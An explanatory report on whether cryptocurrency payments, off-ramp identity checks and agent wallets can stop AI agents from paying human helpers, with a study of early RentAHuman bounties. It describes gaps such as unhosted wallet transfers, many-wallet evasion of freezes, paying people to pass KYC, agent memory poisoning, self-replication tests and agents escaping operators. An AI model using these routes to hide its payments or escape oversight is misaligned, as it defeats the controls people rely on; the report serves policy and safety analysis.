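# Cryptocurrency payments and off-ramp checks as a limit on AI systems paying human helpers

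## How a stablecoin payment reaches a person, and where identity is checked

Cryptocurrency is money in the form of entries on a shared digital record, and anyone, including a computer program, can hold and send it without opening a bank account. AI agents, the AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, are therefore likely to pay with it. They would have to pay people for tasks that need a human body, such as collecting a parcel, signing for a delivery or looking round a flat. According to the PYMNTS trade-press article *Crypto Wallets Just Got Rebuilt for a World Run by AI*, banks require government-issued ID and credit cards require a physical applicant. An agent can supply neither, while a crypto wallet "exists independently of human identity".

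An AI system may be able to pay a stranger to run an errand without anyone checking who is paying. Here, the helper is the person who does the task, and the payer is whoever controls the wallet the money comes from, which may be a person, a state service or an AI system. Governments have put the duty to check identity on businesses, and a payment can go from the payer's wallet to the helper's with no business in between. Helpers who want ordinary money will usually have to show identification later, when they sell the coins, but the payer may never deal with anyone required to check theirs.

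### Wallets, keys and stablecoins

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions. Many computers keep identical copies of it and follow the same procedure to add new entries. On the blockchains that carry most stablecoin payments, such as Ethereum and Tron, anyone can read the whole ledger. A user appears as an address, a string of letters and digits, which they control with a key pair.

Wallet software creates a private key and a matching address. The private key is a random number, and Ethereum allows about 10^77 of them, so in practice two users will never choose the same one. The software calculates a public key from the private key, and the address from the public key. Neither calculation can feasibly be reversed, so the owner can share the address without revealing the private key. To send money, the software uses the private key to compute a digital signature on an instruction such as "move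 600 tokens from this address to that one". The computers on the network confirm that the signature matches the address and that the address holds enough tokens. They do not check who has the key, so a program can hold one and sign payments just as a person can.

An unhosted (or self-hosted) wallet is one whose user alone holds the private key. With a hosted account, a company such as the exchange Coinbase holds the keys and records what it owes each customer, much as a bank does. A business that exchanges, holds or transfers cryptocurrency for customers is a crypto service provider. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, uses the term "virtual asset service provider". According to FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026), that term does not cover companies that only make unhosted wallets,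 so the standards do not require them to ask their users for anything.

A stablecoin is a token on a blockchain meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. In the common type, the issuer takes in dollars, creates the same number of tokens, keeps the dollars or government bonds in reserve and promises to buy tokens back at face value. The two largest are Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC. FATF counted 259 stablecoins in circulation at the end of June 2025 and put their total value at $316 billion that October. Stablecoins appeal to helpers because a payment of 600 USDC should still be worth $600 by the weekend, when $600 in bitcoin may have fallen to $550.

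A stablecoin is a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain, that keeps a table of addresses and balances. When someone sends tokens, the program lowers the sender's balance and raises the recipient's. The issuer usually writes and maintains this program, so it keeps some power over tokens after selling them.

### Following $600 from payer to helper

Suppose an AI agent agrees, over a messaging app, to pay a stranger $600 in stablecoins for a few days of errands. The payment has four stages: the agent gets the coins, the agent sends them, the helper holds them, and the helper spends them or exchanges them for ordinary money.

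The payer can get coins from the issuer, from an exchange or from another holder. Issuers sell mostly to exchanges and institutions, and must identify these direct customers. An ordinary buyer goes to an exchange, which must carry out "know your customer" (KYC) checks to establish who the buyer is, normally from a name, a date of birth, an address and an identity document. The exchange makes these checks when the customer opens an account, and should look more closely if the customer's later behaviour seems unusual. If a person bought the $600 on an exchange and moved it to the agent's wallet, the exchange has that person's name on file. If the coins came from another unhosted wallet, perhaps as payment for work the agent had sold, there may have been no identity check.

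US regulators have considered closing this gap by making issuers identify everyone who later holds their coin. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* that FinCEN, the Treasury's money-laundering office, and the banking agencies preliminarily rejected this "global" duty as unfeasible. Their June proposal limits an issuer's KYC duties to the customers it serves directly. A coin can change hands many times before anybody cashes it in for dollars, and the issuer has no dealings with the people in the middle (PYMNTS, *Stablecoin KYC Debate Moves to Exchanges and Wallets*, 2026). A federal banking regulator issued a separate rule in October under the US stablecoin statute of July 2025, but the customer-identification, money-laundering and sanctions rules for issuers were all still proposals in early November, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's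 *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026).

At the sending stage, everything depends on which kind of wallet each side uses.

| Payer's wallet | Helper's wallet | Business present | Names it has from its own checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | Hosted | A provider on each side | Payer and helper |
| Hosted | Unhosted | Payer's provider | Payer |
| Unhosted | Hosted | Helper's provider | Helper |
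| Unhosted | Unhosted | None | Neither |

The bottom row shows a peer-to-peer transfer. FATF acknowledges that its standards do not explicitly cover these transfers because, except for sanctions, they place duties on intermediaries rather than individuals. No business has a duty to report a suspicious transfer either. Nobody knows how common these transfers are. FATF tried to measure them in 2021 but could not give a figure because the data companies it relied on disagreed too widely.

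The other rows fall under FATF's Travel Rule, which requires crypto service providers to collect the names of the sender and recipient and pass them on with the transfer. If the other wallet is unhosted, there is no second provider to receive the names, but FATF still expects the first provider to collect them. Of the governments that answer FATF's surveys, 83% now have such a law (FATF 2026, July update), though enforcement lags.

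A French case in FATF's March report illustrates the second row of the table. In early 2025 a provider in France noticed that a retail customer was sending small, frequent amounts of stablecoin to an outside wallet for no evident reason. Blockchain analysis software linked the receiving wallet directly to addresses already under sanctions for terrorist financing, and the provider sent the French authorities a report that included the customer's identification data. The provider knew who the payer was from the start because he had used a hosted account, but it could only suspect who the recipient was.

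In the third row, an AI agent pays from an unhosted wallet into the helper's exchange account. The exchange ought to record who sent the money, but the only person it can readily ask is the helper, who may know the payer only by a screen name. Some regulators are stricter. According to FATF, providers in Singapore should accept transfers involving an unhosted wallet only when the wallet belongs to the customer, and should verify that it does. Under that rule, the stranger's $600 should not go directly into the helper's account. But the helper could still receive it in their own wallet and then transfer it to the exchange, so the rule does not identify the stranger.

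While the helper holds the coins in an unhosted wallet, the issuer is the only company with any power over them. An issuer freeze blocks the tokens held at one address so that the owner cannot move them, and the issuer does not need the owner's name to do it. A sanctions listing is a government's public designation of a person, firm or wallet address that its nationals, both individuals and companies, may not deal with. Exchanges and issuers screen customers and transfers against these lists.

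Both measures work only if someone has already identified the address. FATF calls the approach reactive because issuers typically block a wallet after a police request or a sanctions listing. A single $600 payment for errands is unlikely to prompt either. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/CFT Sanctions Framework for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*, the Treasury's anti-money-laundering and sanctions offices have proposed requiring issuers to maintain the technical capability to block, freeze and reject impermissible transactions.

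A stablecoin could instead allow transfers only between identified owners. FATF describes a Swiss financial institution that plans a franc stablecoin with an allow-list, a list of approved addresses in the contract itself. The coin will move only between wallets whose owners a bank or a regulated provider has identified, including unhosted wallets. The $600 could not leave the payer's wallet until somebody had checked both parties. This is the only design in FATF's report under which the answer to the question about the errand would clearly be no. FATF concedes that people who want privacy may go elsewhere. Blocking known bad addresses remains the more common method. USDT and USDC circulate without an allow-list, so an AI system that wanted to avoid the Swiss coin could easily use another.

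Most helpers meet a check at the last stage. An issuer typically redeems coins only for its direct customers, so a helper paid 600 USDC for an errand has to sell the coins elsewhere. Any service that turns cryptocurrency into ordinary money is an off-ramp, and the usual one is an exchange. A regulated exchange must collect customer information, screen the customer against sanctions lists and apply the Travel Rule where it covers the transfer. Some cash desks, shops and brokers also swap cryptocurrency for cash. Some of these are licensed and ask customers questions, while FATF calls the unlicensed ones a "critical loophole". A helper whose landlord accepts USDT may not need an off-ramp, though FATF says data on such spending remain limited.

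### From an address to a name

The ledger permanently and publicly records the $600 payment's sending address, receiving address, amount and time. An analyst can therefore trace the money from the helper's address back to the payer's, then to the address that funded the payer, and so on, but each step shows only an address. FATF calls this information "inherently pseudonymous". Even the issuer, which can see every balance in its own coin, has no customer data for an unhosted wallet.

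Investigators can link an address to a person when the coins pass through someone who keeps records. Blockchain analytics companies label addresses that belong to known exchanges and other services. If the payer's coins came from an exchange, investigators can use a lawful request to ask that exchange whose account sent them. They can also trace the coins forward to where the helper sold them. FATF adds open-source research, automatic alerts on an address and ordinary detective work to these methods. Detective work may matter most for errands, because if police find the helper, the helper can show them the payer's messages.

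A case from Singapore illustrates how much an investigator can learn from the blockchain alone. A licensed payment company reviewed its transfers and found that two of the wallets it held had received $5.9 million and $250,000 in USDT from one outside wallet. That outside wallet had earlier received $200,000 from another with links to terrorist financing, and the issuer had already blocked it. All of this came from tracing addresses on the blockchain, and FATF's account of the case does not identify the outside wallet's owner.

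Payments can also be hard to trace. Transfers between two customers of the same exchange usually appear only in the exchange's own books, and coins that move from one blockchain to another are harder to follow. Analytics companies classify addresses differently from one another, so their results are difficult to compare.

A successful trace ends at an account held by a person or a firm. If the payer is an AI agent, that account holder is whoever put money into its wallet, and they may not have known that the agent would hire anyone. If the agent earned the coins, the trace leads to its customers, who know even less about the hiring.

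### Who has to answer

The off-ramp business checks the identity of its customer, the helper. It can see the address that the coins came from and may ask the helper to explain the payment, but the payer has no account there, so the check doesn't establish who paid.

The best evidence of how much such a check can achieve comes from another FATF case study, about an Indian exchange. The exchange noticed a group of customers who logged in from Southeast Asia and only deposited USDT, sold it at once and withdrew rupees to a bank. Their phones were off or out of reach. Staff eventually reached 21 of them on a messaging platform, and they said they worked in construction, restaurants and similar jobs. Several customers shared a device. Six were on an official list of Indian travellers who had not come home, and 241 of the locations that users had shared were in or around scam compounds in Cambodia.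 Indian authorities concluded that workers in the compounds were sending wages to their families through a payment company in the region. In October 2025 they began proceedings against the company and blocked it in India.

The exchange held only the names of its own customers, and from there the authorities identified an intermediary and a set of locations. FATF's description of the case does not name the people who ran the compounds and paid the wages. The exchange also had hundreds of accounts behaving alike, which gave it much more to notice than one helper selling $600 once.

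Off-ramp checks can identify a helper as a witness, but only after the errand is over, and the helper may know nothing about the payer beyond a username. The checks can also deter people from taking work from strangers, provided they foresee trouble cashing out and have no easier place to sell their stablecoins.

Whether a control works therefore depends on which of three separate effects is wanted. It can stop the payment, so that the helper never receives the coins or cannot use them. It can identify the helper, giving a business or an authority the legal name of the person who did the task. Or it can identify the payer, the person or organisation behind the wallet that paid. A freeze can stop the $600 without identifying anyone. An exchange with good KYC can identify the helper and still let the $600 through. A payer who used a hosted account has given a name to a provider, even if the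 helper is never found.

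## Wallets built for AI agents

An AI agent could generate its own private key and keep stablecoins in an unhosted wallet without any company's help. Since 2025 several firms have offered agents ready-made wallets. They include Coinbase, the stablecoin issuer Circle, the crypto payments company MoonPay and, since November 2026, Visa. If an agent paid the $600 for errands from one of these wallets, the firm might know who owned the wallet and might be able to block the transfer, depending on how it built the wallet.

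### How software pays with x402

The wallets from Coinbase, Circle and MoonPay all support x402, a standard that lets a program buy something from a website without having an account there. It uses 402, one of the numbered status codes that web servers attach to their replies, such as 404 for a missing page. The web's early designers set aside 402 for "Payment Required", expecting browsers to pay for pages as people read them, but that never caught on. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by university and industry researchers, attributes this to people finding it too much effort to judge whether each page was worth a few cents. Software can decide by rule, and Coinbase revived the code for x402 in May 2025, according to the security analysis *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026).

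Suppose the agent wants to buy a map lookup for two cents before it sends a helper out. The purchase goes like this:

1. The agent's software asks the seller's server for the map data.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price, the token it accepts, the address to pay and a one-time number.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to move two cents of USDC to that address, and the software repeats the request with the signature attached.
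4. The server, or an outside service called a facilitator, checks the signature and submits the transfer to the blockchain.
5. The server delivers the map data along with the details of the payment.

Step 3 relies on a feature of the USDC contract that lets an owner sign a transfer and someone else submit it, so the agent does not need to hold the blockchain's own currency to pay network fees. Cards are poorly suited to purchases this small. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives the example of a flat $0.30 fee in Visa's US schedule for certain supermarket debit transactions, which would use up nearly all of a 31-cent payment. Card payments also commonly take one to three business days to settle.

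Fees matter much less for the errand. At the standard US online card rate quoted in the same paper, 2.9% plus 30 cents, the fee on a $600 payment would be $17.70. An agent would have a stronger reason than fees to pay a helper in stablecoins if it had no bank account or card of its own.

In an x402 exchange, the seller sees an address and a valid signature, and nobody asks for a name. No company decides who may take part, because anyone can write buyer, seller or facilitator software, as *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (2025) points out. The ledger doesn't show that a program made the purchase. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), an x402 payment looks the same there as any other USDC transfer that uses this kind of signed authorisation, and the ledger doesn't record the exchange of web messages.

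Someone who collects parcels for a living probably doesn't run a web server, so x402 is an awkward way to pay them. The agent would more likely send a plain transfer to the helper's address or hire through a marketplace such as RentAHuman. The same wallets can usually do both.

### Wallets that a company helps to run

According to Coinbase's documentation, the owner opens an Agentic Wallet with an email address and a one-time code sent to it. The agent can then hold USDC, send it and pay over x402. An email address is poor evidence of identity. Coinbase may learn more about the owner when they buy coins, because the documentation for Base, the blockchain Coinbase built, lists the firm's own service for buying cryptocurrency as the way to add funds. But the wallet has an ordinary blockchain address, so other people can also send USDC to it.

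Coinbase has more control over spending. It keeps the private key on its own systems, where the agent's language model cannot read it, so every payment needs Coinbase's signature. The owner can cap the amount per session and per transaction, according to Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets*. Coinbase also screens each transfer against the sanctions lists of OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, and blocks any match before it reaches the blockchain. A stranger who runs errands is probably not on those lists, so the $600 would go through if the owner's caps allowed it.

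Circle's wallets use multi-party computation, in which the user and Circle each hold a share of the key and both must take part in every signature. Circle can't move the money on its own, but it can decline to sign, and it blocks transfers that involve sanctioned parties. By default, Circle limits spending to 100 USDC a month on each blockchain, so paying the $600 on any one of them would take six months. The owner can change this by setting caps per transaction, day, week and month, and confirming them with a code sent by email. Circle rejects any request that exceeds the limits.

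The owner can also give Circle a list of approved recipients, and the wallet will then send USDC only to them. Of the available limits, this one would do the most to prevent an agent from hiring a stranger, because the agent could not pay a new helper until the owner added the helper's address to the list.

These limits depend on keeping the agent out of the owner's inbox. Circle warns owners that anyone who can read the inbox can log in and change the spending rules, and tells them to type in the login code themselves instead of giving the agent access to their email. This advice is inconvenient for owners who want an assistant that reads their email. The code shows that someone controls the inbox, but not who they are or whether they are a person.

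MoonPay, whose main business is selling cryptocurrency for ordinary money, launched its agent software in February 2026 and described it as "non-custodial", meaning that the company does not hold the coins (MoonPay, 2026). The wallet is stored on the owner's computer, and MoonPay's help page states that the keys never leave that machine. MoonPay requires identity checks (KYC) for some features, including converting ordinary money into crypto and the virtual accounts that accept bank payments, so it can refuse to sell coins to an owner who fails the check. Once the coins are in the wallet, MoonPay cannot hold them back because it has no share of the key, and any spending limit has to run on the owner's machine or in a smart contract.

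In July 2026 MoonPay added PayBox, a wallet for people who don't write code. Users can connect it to the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT and let the chatbot buy things. They can fund it from a bank account or with cryptocurrency, according to Fortune (2026).

The spending limits in each of these products mainly protect the owner from their own agent, and an owner who wants the agent to pay strangers can raise them. Protection for other people comes from the sanctions screening.

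An agent that creates its own unhosted wallet has none of these safeguards, so only the coin's issuer can stop the $600. Allen and colleagues point out that designers could instead build limits into the blockchain side, such as a cap on the agent's spending or a "circuit breaker" that suspends its permissions when spending suddenly speeds up. But someone would have to set such a limit before the agent started spending, and an agent that set up its own wallet would have little reason to add one.

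### Visa's cardholder check

Visa's approach starts with a person who already has a bank account. In October 2025, Visa published its Trusted Agent Protocol, which helps online shops distinguish a customer's shopping agent from a malicious bot (Visa, 2025). Thirteen months later, it extended the check to an experimental wallet called Visa CLI, according to The Block's *Visa launches experimental AI agent wallet for eligible US users* (2026). The wallet lets agents earn and spend OUSD, a dollar stablecoin.

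The owner enters a US Visa card and completes a one-time-code check with the issuing bank. Visa then records the agent's public key in a directory. The agent signs its requests with the matching private key, and a business can check the signature against the directory to confirm that a request came from a registered agent. *Visa Launches an Agent Wallet That Lets AI Agents Earn Stablecoins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the card only ties the agent to a cardholder and does not fund its spending. One card can cover up to 25 agents, each with its own key and spending limits.

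According to Faisal, Visa says the check is not KYC, business verification or sanctions screening. But the bank will have identified the cardholder when it opened the account, so an investigator with a registered agent's key could probably trace it through Visa and the bank to a name. Visa also excludes corporate cards and prepaid cards, which may have no named holder on file. None of the other three firms requires anything comparable before an agent can pay.

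By default, the owner of a Visa agent wallet must approve every payment, and the agent can't raise its own limit, according to CryptoPotato's *Visa Launches AI Agent Wallet That Lets US Users Earn OUSD*. Only the owner can add or withdraw money. Visa screens the request in each task before an agent sees it. It could presumably also remove an agent from the directory, and a marketplace that required registration would then reject that agent. But the directory doesn't let Visa block coin transfers from other wallets.

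Taskmarket, the first marketplace to use Visa's check, reserves some tasks for verified agents, so the check covers the agent that does the work and receives the money. In the errand, the helper would want to know about the agent that posts the job and pays. Visa's original protocol did cover paying agents, since it showed shops that an agent had authority to buy for someone. A hiring marketplace could require the same proof from anyone who posts a job. Until marketplaces or helpers insist on it, an agent whose owner prefers to stay unknown can pay from a different wallet.

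The scheme is also small for now. Users need an invitation and an eligible US card. Cuy Sheffield, who heads Visa Crypto Labs, illustrated the launch with the example of a company in Kansas City posting a $10 task for a short video advert and a student in Mumbai accepting it. The student would need a US Visa card to register an agent.

### Where the money would come from

An agent with a wallet still needs money to pay anyone, and the simplest source is its user. For example, a user might put $1,000 into the wallet and ask the agent to organise a house move, using the money to hire help. If the user bought the coins on an exchange, investigators can trace the payment to the user, who can also read the agent's records and switch it off.

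Earnings are the second possibility. On the day after Visa's launch, The Block found more than 25 open tasks for verified agents on Taskmarket, with rewards of 10 to 50 OUSD. An agent would have to win 12 to 60 of these tasks to pay for the $600 errand. It would also have to beat other agents, because Taskmarket pays only for the result that the buyer accepts. Coinbase's documentation also describes agents selling their own data or services to other agents over x402. These examples show that agents can compete for paid work, but not that any agent earns enough to employ people. In Visa's scheme, the earnings go into the owner's wallet anyway.

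A third way for an AI to get funds is to steal them. Allen and colleagues note that Anthropic's Mythos model found and exploited previously unknown software flaws on its own, a skill that would help a thief. Agents can also be victims of theft. Researchers cited in the survey planted false material in the memory of agents built with ElizaOS, a framework for agents that manage cryptocurrency, and induced them to make unauthorised transactions. An AI that stole its funds would face a greater risk of having them frozen than one that earned them, because complaints from victims give police and the issuer a reason to look at the address.

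### Tests of whether AI can open accounts

An AI with no user to fund it would probably need its own accounts on a cloud service or an exchange. The best-known test of this is RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025 and which covers the separate skills a model would need to copy itself onto outside computers and keep running there. According to Allen and colleagues' summary of the results, models managed many of the component tasks, such as renting machines from cloud providers and writing self-spreading programs. They did not complete the whole process, and they had particular trouble with identity verification.

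So identity checks did get in the way of the models that RepliBench tested, but those models are now old. The survey also cites the research organisation METR, which found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs that the pace was picking up. Even at the slower rate, agents in late 2026 would manage tasks about six times as long as those of spring 2025. But being able to work for longer doesn't give an AI the passport and live face that an identity check may require. It remains an open question whether an AI could pass with a false identity, as some of North Korea's remote workers have at exchanges.

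The survey also cites Pan and colleagues, who found that existing models could make a live, separate copy of themselves on the same machine. This is much easier than moving to a new machine because the model needs no new account or payment.

An AI that can't pass know-your-customer (KYC) checks can't buy coins on an exchange, but it can still receive them in an unhosted wallet and send them to a human helper. If it pays in stablecoins, the helper goes through the off-ramp identity check, which they can pass honestly.

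### Does a wallet make an agent autonomous?

Companies that sell agent wallets often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. Coinbase's launch page is subtitled "Give Your Agents the Power of Autonomy" and offers to take an agent "from zero to autonomous" in under two minutes. Allen and colleagues list this idea among the misconceptions of their field, arguing that it confuses two meanings of "autonomous". AI researchers call a system autonomous when it acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed instructions, while blockchain developers call a program autonomous when nobody can tamper with it or shut it down.

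They argue that a wallet doesn't make a model more intelligent or stop the operator from turning off the servers it runs on. It does give the agent automation, because the agent can pay without a person approving each transaction. A bank with a programmable interface could offer the same automation without a blockchain. They acknowledge that a blockchain payment system may be better at treating an agent's transactions like anyone else's, and may be harder to censor.

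Coinbase's wallet for AI agents has a spending cap and a sanctions filter, and Coinbase holds the key, so an agent using it is far from independent.

But an agent doesn't have to be autonomous in either sense to hire a stranger. Automation is enough to let it send $600 without a person checking the payment first. The survey's argument therefore works against the marketing claims but does little to address concerns about unsupervised hiring.

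The reply is also somewhat weaker if nobody controls the servers. The survey discusses "unstoppable autonomous agents", which have escaped their operators or which somebody deployed to run without one. A wallet would be very useful to such an agent, because it could pay for the computers it runs on as well as for helpers. The survey treats current models as still unable to copy themselves onto outside computers, so this is a risk to prepare for and does not describe any wallet now on sale.

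### How an AI payer differs from a human one

Human payers can also use unhosted wallets and false screen names, so an AI is not unusual in being hard to identify. The first difference is that an AI has no legal identity, so even a successful trace ends with the people who funded the agent or bought from it. Allen and colleagues see a gap in US law. Under FinCEN's 2013 guidance, businesses that exchange or administer virtual currency have duties that people who only use it do not. If no human directs an agent's transactions, Allen and colleagues write, it is unclear who enforcement would target.

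An AI also has no body, so it cannot be arrested. Identifying payers works partly because people who expect to be caught behave differently, and the survey suggests that agents respond less than humans do to legal, financial and reputational consequences. Its researchers therefore want limits that act at the moment of payment, because an agent gets a bad reputation only after the harm has happened. Of the controls on the $600, a check that names the payer afterwards would deter an AI less than a person, while a cap or a block on the transfer works equally well on both.

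A program can also manage thousands of wallets more easily than a person, who has to keep track of them. Computer scientists call one actor's use of many false identities a Sybil attack, and the survey describes it as a basic problem for any system that doesn't check who its users are. If one address were frozen, a payer with many wallets would lose only the coins there. Visa's design is less vulnerable to this because 25 agents on one card still lead back to one cardholder.

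An AI payer is weaker than a human one in that it runs on somebody's computer. If investigators can trace the agent to its operator or the company hosting it, that company can switch off the server and stop all of the agent's activity, including any payments it has not yet made.

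## RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents hire people

RentAHuman is a website where AI agents can hire people for errands and other tasks in the physical world. Its founders, cryptocurrency engineer Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani, opened it on 1 February 2026. People list their skills, location and hourly rate, and an agent can search the listings, then choose and pay someone. An agent with $600 to spend on errands could find a helper there without already knowing anyone. The company running the site would be an intermediary between payer and helper, and could check who is paying.

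### How an agent hires someone

An agent connects through an ordinary programming interface (API) or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI models use outside tools. The company's instructions for developers, which Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp* reproduces in a version from May 2026, describe these steps:

1. The agent registers with a name and an email address and receives a key for its account. No person has to take part, although a human operator can link the agent to their own account instead.
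2. The agent searches the profiles and either approaches one person or posts a task, which the site calls a bounty. One bounty can hire up to 500 people.
3. People apply, and the agent accepts one or more of them.
4. A standard account receives a link to a payment page run by Stripe, a company that processes card payments. Once somebody pays, the money sits in escrow, out of both sides' reach until the work is done. Enterprise accounts skip this step and pay afterwards.
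5. The helper does the task and sends proof.
6. The agent approves the work, which releases the money. If the agent does nothing, the helper receives the money automatically, two days after the deadline in the company's example. If the agent opens a dispute, the money stays frozen until the site's staff decide.

The proof is typically a photo with a timestamp or location data, according to Becher (2026) in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*.

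The agent's account has a cryptographic key pair, much like a wallet. According to the developer instructions, this makes it impossible to impersonate an agent. The key does prevent another program from posting under the same identifier, but it doesn't show who runs the agent, and the same software lets one agent create several identities and switch between them.

A reporter who signed up as a helper in February logged in with a Gmail account and entered her name, location, skills and social media links, according to Hindustan Times' *I applied to work for an AI*. She could also pay $9.99 a month by credit card to become "verified", which came with a blue tick and a higher place in the listings. A card payment is some evidence of identity, but the site did not ask for a passport at that point.

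### Which payments involve an identity check

In its first weeks the site paid helpers in cryptocurrency, though reports differ on which kinds. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* mentions stablecoins, The News' *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* mentions Ethereum or stablecoins, and the Hindustan Times reporter saw only bitcoin and Ethereum. By March, Becher was listing cryptocurrency, Stripe and platform credits. In July, API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*, a profile of the site's programming interface, said escrow could be funded either by card through Stripe or with USDC. The interface also shows agents the wallet addresses on helpers' profiles, so an agent could pay a helper without using escrow.

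| Route | Who could name the payer | Who could name the helper |
|---|---|---|
| Card into escrow, payout to a bank account | The bank that issued the card | Stripe and the helper's bank |
| USDC into escrow | An exchange, if the payer bought the coins there | Depends on how the helper takes the money |
| Coins sent straight to the helper's wallet | An exchange, if the payer bought the coins there | An exchange, if the helper sells the coins there |

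Only the card route normally brings a KYC check on the payer, because a bank issues the card. Stripe reserves the right to verify people who pay through its checkout but does not promise to do so every time, according to its *Consumer Terms of Service*. It focuses more on recipients. Stripe's *Create recipients* describes a form where they enter their details, while Stripe handles bank data and identity verification. The requirements vary by country, and in some a name and a bank account are enough to start, according to *Power payments for your marketplace*.

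If the $600 went through the card page, a bank would have the payer's name before the errand began. If it went into escrow as USDC, RentAHuman would have an email address and a blockchain address, and could still hold the money back.

### What people posted in the first two weeks

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) was the first study to measure what the site's users wanted done. On 20 February, the two independent researchers downloaded all 303 bounties then visible through the site's public interface, posted since 5 February. These bounties offered 12,049 places for workers. The home page showed the same number as its total of "bounties", so the site was apparently counting places rather than tasks.

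The server gave each poster's identifier a prefix based on how the poster had connected. Of the 303 bounties, 204 came from the ordinary website, 52 from the API and 47 from MCP. The study calls the 99 API and MCP bounties (32.7%) programmatic. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters "human", including all 99 programmatic ones, so helpers could not tell which tasks came through software.

The researchers separately read all 303 bounties and marked each one as relevant to security or not. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 for this step. Kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

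κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which they agreed and p_e is the share expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The reported value doesn't fit the study's other numbers. The researchers disagreed on 24 bounties, so p_o is 0.92, and kappa for yes-or-no labels can then be at most about 0.84. If each of them marked roughly a sixth of the bounties, as the final results suggest, kappa would be nearer 0.7. That is still fairly good agreement, but it makes the labels less certain than the reported value implies.

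They then sorted the marked bounties into six classes, with a reported kappa of 0.81.

| Class of abuse | Bounties | Median price per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Open email accounts in bulk |
| Posing as someone else | 4 | $60 an hour | Attend job interviews under another person's profile |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Phone a public library to confirm its opening hours |
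| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Follow an account, with 500 places on offer |
| Login codes | 1 | $60 | Help with one-time passcodes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Join a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

The median price for all the bounties was $25, excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars each. The paper's abstract describes this figure as the median price of abuse, though it isn't limited to abusive bounties. Prices ranged from $1 to $1,000, and more than a third were under $10. Almost all posters set their prices in dollars or euros, and only 13 used cryptocurrency.

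Some of the bounties counted as abuse look harmless. The largest class includes the calls to the library and a request for GPS-tagged photos of a glacier. Mehta and Deshkumar count these because the same method could collect information about a target. That is reasonable as a warning, but the figure is too high if read as a count of crimes. On the other hand, they left out any bounty they could not agree on after discussion.

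The referral bounties paid people a few dollars in cryptocurrency to register on financial platforms and complete identity checks (KYC). Another bounty, in the account-fraud class, offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform and drew 35 applications. The platforms would be verifying real people with real documents, although someone else had paid to have the accounts opened. In principle, an AI that cannot pass an identity check could pay a person to pass one.

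### The safeguards the study tested

Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules and ran them over the same 303 bounties. Five rules flagged wording about account creation, shared passwords, login codes, confidentiality or impersonation, and buying followers. Another flagged contact or payment outside the site, and the last flagged bounties that offered many places at a low price. Together the rules flagged 52 bounties (17.2%), and the researchers judged one of these harmless. They found no sign that the site was screening content in this period.

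The result is encouraging, but the test was weak because the researchers wrote the rules after reading and labelling the bounties and didn't try them on new ones. The counts also don't match, because the rules caught 51 cases of abuse but the six classes add up to only 35. The researchers concede that a careful poster could reword a task to get past the rules. The rules also check only what a bounty asks for, so a bounty for collecting a parcel would pass no matter who was paying.

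The sample also covers only two weeks at the launch of a new site, and 57% of the bounties date from the first five days. The researchers could not see private messages or deleted bounties. They tried only one task themselves, in which one of them followed an Instagram page, sent a screenshot and never heard back. They suspect this is common, because 35 of the 37 bounties marked "completed" had no worker assigned. But a poster who tested the site, or who paid a helper outside it, could leave the same record.

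### Many workers and few jobs

Two days after the launch the site claimed over 73,000 registered workers, but Futurism's *Meat Space* reported that only 83 profiles were visible. The site's claimed total reached 539,000 by 20 February, and JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a legal commentary from July, gives the platform's figure as more than 776,000. Signing up takes a few minutes, so these totals reflect how many people were curious or wanted work, and are weak evidence of how much work there was.

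Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* found only 81 agents listed, against more than 160,000 people. In the February data, workers had filled under 3% of the places on offer. According to Becher, Tani said more than 5,500 jobs had been finished by March. Even if that is right, fewer than one job had been finished for every hundred people registered. Becher also reports that the founders were sorting out payment errors by hand.

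Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, spent two days on the site in February and earned nothing. No agent contacted him even when he asked for only $5 an hour, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He applied for a $10 task to listen to a podcast and post about it, and got no reply. An agent called Adi then offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to the AI company Anthropic for a start-up, and sent him ten messages within 24 hours when he hesitated. The Hindustan Times reporter applied to describe the taste of cheese and had not been hired when she wrote her article.

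In its first weeks, the site may have earned more from people seeking work than from agents offering it. Liteplo claims it reached $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks of launch, according to *RentAHuman*, a profile by Y Combinator, a start-up investor that backed the company. If all of that revenue came from the $9.99 badge, the site would have had about 2,000 subscribers.

Growth has since slowed sharply. RentAHuman claimed a little over 787,000 profiles on its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, in early December, about 11,000 more than in July. The page now invites people as well as agents to post tasks, and advertises sign-holding campaigns, user testing and the collection of "human data". The company's account on Y Combinator's site describes gathering data for AI and robotics firms, such as recordings of household chores. The developer instructions from May exclude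 ongoing data-collection programmes from the agents' interface, so agents do not do the hiring for some of the site's newer business.

### How many tasks came from an AI acting alone

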